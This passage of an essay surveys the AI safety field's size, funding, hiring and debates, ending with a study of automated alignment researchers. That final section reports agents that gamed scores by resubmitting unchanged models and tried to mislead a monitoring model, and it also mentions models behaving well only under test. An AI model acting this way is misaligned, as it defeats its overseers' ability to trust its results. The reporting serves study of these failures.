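Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review shows that plenty of research on AI reliability has nothing to do with extinction. This finding partly reflects their search, which accepted any AI paper containing a word that begins with "robust", "safe" or "align". The search ended in November 2023 and mostly left out preprints and online forums, where much of the work on extinction appears. They acknowledge these gaps. They also rely on a similarity between AI researchers and safety engineers, who both want systems that withstand surprises.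 But this similarity doesn't show that AI researchers use safety engineers' methods or employ safety engineers.

AISI has done the most to fund outsiders' participation. It launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with governments, companies and charities as partners. AISI's *Our priority research areas* groups the project's problems by discipline, so an economist or cryptographer can go straight to the relevant questions. *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* explains that the institute chose areas because it thought the safety community underrated them. Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project*, a listing for grant applicants, includes learning theory, probability, game theory, cognitive science and interpretability among these areas.

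AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Total funding reached £27 million, about £450,000 per project. AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says the institute is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

The programme is narrower than its emphasis on many disciplines suggests. Most of its areas are mathematical or computational, and none are in law or safety engineering. It also excludes biology, which is reasonable for a programme about misaligned systems but leaves research on malicious use to other funders.

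Irving argues for the project on the grounds that a single new idea can make an impossible problem easy. His main example is public-key cryptography, which rests on the discovery that some calculations are easy to do and very hard to reverse. He thinks the chance of finding such an idea is higher in alignment than in a mature field because few kinds of expert have looked at it. But the researchers who published public-key cryptography in the 1970s were already working on cryptography, so the example shows how much one idea can change, not that outsiders are likely to find it.

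### Who does the work now

Few good figures exist on which disciplines AI safety researchers trained in, but the entry requirements of training programmes give some indication. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists programmes for people outside the usual academic routes, many of which don't require a doctorate or earlier publications in machine learning. But ARENA, a London course for engineers who want to move into alignment, expects applicants to program in Python and know basic linear algebra, calculus and probability. An experienced accident investigator might not meet these requirements.

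The range of programmes is widening. By November 2026, Larkin's list included a paid fellowship for senior security professionals and a course in Washington for technical people moving into policy. GovAI, which studies AI governance, had opened part of its London fellowship to people who work in communications, operations and programme management.

*What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* analyses three years of safety and security jobs advertised on 80,000 Hours' website. Leadership posts most often required management skills combined with operations, strategy or policy, while research and technical skills mattered little. AI labs often wanted people who knew information security. Employers often asked for research skills combined with another skill, such as software engineering or management.

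Employers also want experience. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* examined the public job listings of eight safety organisations and found that 46% of the posts had explicitly senior titles and 6% were open to early-career applicants. The sample is small, and most of the remaining titles did not indicate seniority.

Hiring managers seem less strict when asked directly. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, by Conor, concluded that applicants don't need ten years' experience or a rare skill if they show initiative and are willing to learn. Conor was writing for a newsletter that encourages readers to apply for these jobs, so he had a reason to sound hopeful. Both findings could still be true if organisations advertise for experienced people but settle for promising applicants with less experience.

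### Missing managers or missing disciplines?

Many leaders of safety organisations would name a shortage of managers and senior researchers before a shortage of economists. *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* summarises 31 interviews with leading figures in the field and sorts recruits into three types. Connectors link theory to problems that others can test, iterators run experiments, and amplifiers manage and communicate. Large labs mainly wanted experienced iterators to work through a backlog of experiments. Organisations with 10 to 30 staff also prioritised amplifiers. Ryan Kidd of MATS, the training programme behind the interviews, told the podcast Into AI Safety that recruiting amplifiers was the "low hanging fruit" of building the field.

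This shortage is well documented, but the evidence comes from people describing their existing organisations. A laboratory full of machine learning researchers will notice when it has too few people to supervise its experiments, but it may overlook its lack of a safety engineer. It won't advertise for one if nobody there knows what a hazard analysis could find. Job listings therefore can't show that the other disciplines are unnecessary.

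The case for adding a missing discipline is strongest where a specialist has already found something others had missed. Summerfield and colleagues used the history of ape-language research to identify weak comparisons in experiments on scheming, and the biology trial measured what written tests could not. The case for economics and most of the mathematics still depends on hoped-for results, because AISI's grants are recent.

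The two shortages also make each other worse. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports interviews with 13 people who had an average of 15 years' experience in fields such as law, policy, operations and technology. They described entering AI safety as the most complicated career change they had made. An experienced lawyer entering the field needs a colleague who can explain how models work and which legal questions matter, but the field lacks senior people who can do this. AISI offers its grant holders the support of an expert alignment researcher, which may help, but that researcher then has less time to supervise beginners.

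An organisation with more junior researchers than it can supervise would probably gain more from hiring a manager next. A funder can think longer term and consider that a manager helps a team do more of its current work, which is worth less if the team's tests measure the wrong thing.

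## Is the field too small?

People who agree on how many safety researchers there are still disagree about whether the world needs more, because they disagree about what the research can achieve. Some think part of it does harm. A safety organisation can judge its own needs more easily, and can usually tell whether it needs another manager.

Complaints that too few people do this work predate most of the field. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) pointed out that research on avoiding harm to people received much less money than other AI research. It named the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit founded by Yudkowsky, as the most important source of funding and research. Its author relied on a pension to do research.

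### A third of the budget

The best-known demand for a larger field is in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), which *Science* published in 2024. The paper, whose 25 co-authors include the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, calls on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use.

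The paper argues that larger models won't solve some safety problems, so somebody has to work on those problems directly. Few people have done so, which makes further progress more likely. Preparing too early would waste some money, but people who lost control of an advanced system might never regain it. The paper gives no calculation for the one-third share. It describes the amount as comparable to spending on capabilities, but if everything else went to capabilities, they would still get twice as much.

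Even a one-third share might not delay AI for long. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a lab and assumes it gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. At full speed, the lab takes 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms top experts. In the main version of the model, research speed rises with the square root of the compute used for research.

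The lab's two kinds of research use 55 units of compute. A third of that is 18.3 units, which would leave 36.7 for capability research instead of 50:

Relative speed = √(36.7 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.856

Capability research would therefore run about 14% slower. Growth in compute doubles the lab's research capacity every 12 months, so the 18 months would become:

12 × log₂(1 + (2^1.5 − 1) ÷ 0.856) ≈ 19.8 months

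Labs could also take the extra compute from what they use to serve customers, which would leave the release dates of new models unchanged. Gan finds that the cheaper source depends on how a lab already divides its compute. One frontier lab's 2026 accounts show that at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, and at that level it is cheaper to take the compute from capability research.

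In the model, safety research helps most when it comes early, because what researchers learn reduces every later risk. If full-speed development had a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, moving compute from customers to early safety research would cut this to 51%. A 25% chance would fall to 14%. The starting probabilities are judgements, so these results illustrate the argument but don't show how dangerous AI is.

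The proposed one-third share is more than five times the 6% of research compute that Anthropic reported for safety in July 2026. The comparison is rough because the proposal concerns money rather than compute and covers ethics as well as safety. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has made a related proposal to reserve minimum shares of compute for safety research.

Bengio and colleagues also asked companies to commit in advance to specific safety measures they would take if their models developed dangerous abilities. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports on a review of such promises done for the Future of Life Institute. The reviewers said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development near danger thresholds.

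Effective accelerationists, who think that dwelling on AI's risks does more harm than good by slowing progress, dispute that the field is small. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reports their argument that 30,000 safety papers in about five years is a lot for such a young technology. It compares this output with the research on car safety published before the Model T went on sale. The comparison can also support the other side, since American law did not require seat belts in new cars until 1968, sixty years after the Model T.

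A more practical objection is that budgets can grow faster than the supply of people who can use them well. The field already has too few experienced researchers to supervise beginners. If companies had to reach a third within a year, many would probably do so by relabelling existing work.

### A few thousand able people

When McAleese published his 2025 count of about 1,100 people in the field, a reader compared it with 690,900 full-time-equivalent green jobs in Britain and 16.2 million renewable energy jobs worldwide. McAleese replied that whether the field looks small depends on the comparison, and gave as examples the Apollo programme, which employed about 400,000 people, and Newton, who worked out the law of gravitation alone.

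McAleese then listed recent projects that he thought resembled AI safety because each was technical and focused on a specific challenge. He concluded that a few thousand talented and focused people can make progress on a major technical problem. His estimates of the projects' staff sizes came from ChatGPT with web search, so they are rough.

His conclusion is plausible because research results, unlike the work in most green jobs, can be reused. Someone has to install each solar panel, but a training method that makes one model honest might work on thousands of others at little extra cost. Google DeepMind's small protein-folding team is another example in his favour.

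Famous projects are a biased sample, however, because people remember the ones that succeeded. To learn how often a few thousand people are enough, someone would also have to count the failed projects of that size. Safety researchers also have no test of success as clear as whether an Apollo spacecraft had reached the Moon, because a model may behave well only when it detects that someone is testing it.

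Another reader answered McAleese that having too few people would be much worse than having too many. An invented example shows how this argument works. Suppose the field hires 9,000 more people at $500,000 each per year, and a disaster would cost $10 trillion. The hiring pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of disaster by at least:

(9,000 × $500,000) ÷ $10 trillion = 0.045%

That is about 1 in 2,200. The argument is strong if the extra people reduce the risk even slightly, but it fails if they do nothing useful or speed up dangerous development. It also doesn't show that the $4.5 billion a year couldn't prevent more harm elsewhere.

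Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* criticises the belief that a small group of very smart people can save the world. It says safety advocates have long preferred closed meetings and dense blog posts to speaking to the public. The criticism is fair because researchers can't make companies adopt a solution. Even if a few thousand people found one, getting laws passed and enforced might take many more.

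### Better research or more of it?

Researchers outside the safety organisations already write most of the new safety papers. The team that classified papers from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS therefore concluded that the field should try to improve the quality, relevance and long-term impact of the work interested researchers already do, rather than only increase the number of researchers.

The field's uneven coverage of subjects supports this. A funder who could pay for 20 papers might raise the number on interpretability from 657 to 677, or the number on biological risk from 3 to 23. Both would enlarge the field equally, but the second would change what it studies much more. A larger field could also produce more benchmarks that mostly measure general ability, as Ren and colleagues found many already do.

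But the team's data don't show which research is best. The team considered scoring each paper's relevance to existential risk, but found that language models did this poorly and that human judgements sometimes contradicted each other. If funders can't recognise the most useful work in advance, they have a reason to support more projects in the hope that some succeed. Neglected subjects also need researchers. Moving them from popular subjects is one way to provide them, but many interpretability researchers, for example, lack the skills to run a virology laboratory.

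### Resilience and a wider set of harms

In October 2026 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that governments invest far too little in protecting society from many kinds of shock, including those that AI makes worse. They consider warnings of human extinction from AI sincere but wrong, and counterproductive for safety.

Their main example is pandemics. In 2019 a report for the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned that a respiratory pathogen could kill 50 to 80 million people. It put the cost of adequate preparation at $1–2 per person per year in most countries, which would be roughly $8–16 billion a year worldwide. Governments never carried out most of the recommendations that at least 11 high-level panels have made since 2009.

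Narayanan and Kapoor think that cybersecurity is in a worse state, because its specialists don't usually model catastrophes. They accept that swarms of AI agents might disrupt the whole internet and want researchers to study this. They also worry about slow damage, for example when chatbots use news articles to answer questions and fewer readers visit the newspapers that paid for the reporting.

They think AI amplifies existing dangers, so they object to treating biological risk as a problem for alignment researchers. A government that can detect an outbreak quickly and produce vaccines is better prepared both for a natural virus and for one made with AI's help. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they add that restrictions burden AI companies for what other people might do with their products, and can deprive the public of useful tools.

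Researchers in AI ethics also want more attention to present harms, but for different reasons. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* names Timnit Gebru, former co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, as a leading voice in this group. The group's concerns include biased hiring software, surveillance and the power of technology companies. Some members share Silva and Oduro's view that AI safety draws attention away from present harms.

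One response is that AI will not remain a normal technology. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor may be closer to right about jobs in 2035, but thinks AI could change what it means to be human more than any earlier invention. This is a reason to doubt Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast, though good hospitals and secure networks would be useful whichever forecast is right.

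Bengio and colleagues include resilience in the research that their proposed third of the budget would fund, and they reject the idea that researchers must choose between present and future harms. But they expect advanced AI systems eventually to get past defences that people design. Defenders would then need powerful AI of their own, and would first have to learn how to make it safe. Resilience is therefore a good answer to fraud, epidemics and attacks by today's agents, but it can't fully replace alignment research if AI systems become much more capable than the people defending against them.

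### Does safety research at the labs help?

Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 to speed up AI development, but soon began to worry about what AI might do. By early 2024, the institute had concluded that further development would, by default, end in human extinction. It made policy and public communication its priorities, though it still does technical research. It wants an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people until researchers understand such systems much better and can secure them against misuse.

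Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, explain why in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Developers train modern AI systems rather than writing their goals line by line, so they can't choose exactly what a system will pursue. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would have reason to stop people from interfering, and people would not get a second attempt at building it safely. If this is right, safety research at a lab can make today's models behave better without making it safe to build the systems the lab is working towards.

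Other critics say that this research adds to the risk. One complained to 80,000 Hours that its job board listed posts at OpenAI and Anthropic as safety work. He argued that labs can use their safety teams to look responsible, avoid stricter rules and attract idealistic engineers who then help them build larger models. Safety research can also directly improve the labs' products, as reinforcement learning from human feedback did for chatbots.

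Another forum user replied that safety researchers inside a lab can see what it is doing, influence colleagues and report reckless behaviour. The critic agreed that whistleblowing could make their presence worthwhile but doubted that many would take the risk.

Events in 2026 partly support the defender of insiders. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". According to Texas Public Radio, his claims helped prompt Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the heads of other labs to call for a slowdown. *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Soares as saying that about six members of Congress came with questions to a meeting he had planned with one. But Coxon had this effect by leaving, so his case doesn't show that researchers who stay can change a lab's course.

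Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe development is possible. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Amodei puts the usual gap between American and Chinese models at 6 to 12 months, so six weeks is roughly 12–23% of the lead he wants to protect.

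The delay is evidence that a lab will make some sacrifice for safety, but it doesn't show that Anthropic would stop altogether. Anthropic had raised $81 billion on the stock market eleven days earlier, and the reviewers Axios cites say it has already weakened one promise to pause. Amodei also proposes laws that would let regulators block training, which would reduce the need to trust a company's word.

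MIRI and Amodei disagree about whether current methods can produce a safe superintelligence and whether governments could enforce a halt. If a halt is impossible, research inside the labs may be one of the few ways left to reduce the risk, even if it is unlikely to succeed. If governments could enforce a halt in every country, Amodei's concern about authoritarian states would no longer be a reason to continue.

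### Would automated researchers make headcounts obsolete?

These arguments all assume that people do most of the research. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an earlier Anthropic study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, described progress on alignment as "bottlenecked by human researchers", who had more promising ideas than time to test them. If AI agents can do the testing, a small field could produce much more.

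Anthropic tested this on a wider range of problems in August 2026. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes how agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten faults in small language models, including deception, flattering users, leaking private information and reward hacking. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and shared the result with the others.

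The researchers scored each method on three to five benchmarks by how much of the distance to a perfect score it covered:

Gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

A rise from 60% to 80% closes half the gap to 100%. The researchers combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. A method that closed 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another would score √(0.9 × 0.1), or 30%, whereas an ordinary average would give 50%. They rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

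The share of the gap that the best methods closed ranged from 26% for flattery to 96% for reward hacking. The methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety, each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. The best automated method took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human idea on each of the seven. Eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200. Running five agents for 48 hours would cost about $960 at the study's rate of $4 per agent-hour, not counting the chips that train the models.

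Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not test and improve their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 methods all had a true score of 50%, and measurement error had a standard deviation of five points, the luckiest would appear to score about 63%. The success on unseen benchmarks shows that luck can't explain the whole improvement, but the agents' lead over the human researchers is probably smaller than it looks.

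The agents' apparent advantage also depends on the choice of figures. Anthropic says in its summary that the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for the human ideas. It also says that Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 designed safety training for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. Within about 60 hours it closed 65% of the gap, while the version Anthropic released after its full safety training closed 72%. The trial covered only the ten faults, so it doesn't show that Sonnet 5 could replace that full training.

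Automated research could grow without becoming more varied. On flattery, 98% of the agents' methods used the same published technique. The study's monitoring software also caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged model, trying for a higher score by chance, but some had tried to mislead the software that reviewed their plans. The monitor was another copy of Opus 4.8, and Chen and colleagues warn that an agent trying harder to avoid detection could manipulate the tests themselves.

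The biggest limit is that agents need something to measure. They can't improve a model's score on a danger that nobody has built a test for, and some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

Automation speeds up capability work as well, and Claude already leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development. If automation made Anthropic's other research ten times as productive and its safety research three times as productive, both invented figures, the July ratio of 94 to 6, or about 16 to 1, would become a ratio of output of:

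(94 × 10) ÷ (6 × 3) ≈ 52 to 1

Headcounts would then be a poor measure of how much research gets done, and how compute is divided would matter more. Chen and colleagues still expect people to choose or build the benchmarks and refine the methods that agents find. A count of the people able to do that would be more useful than a count of everyone in the field, but nobody has published one.
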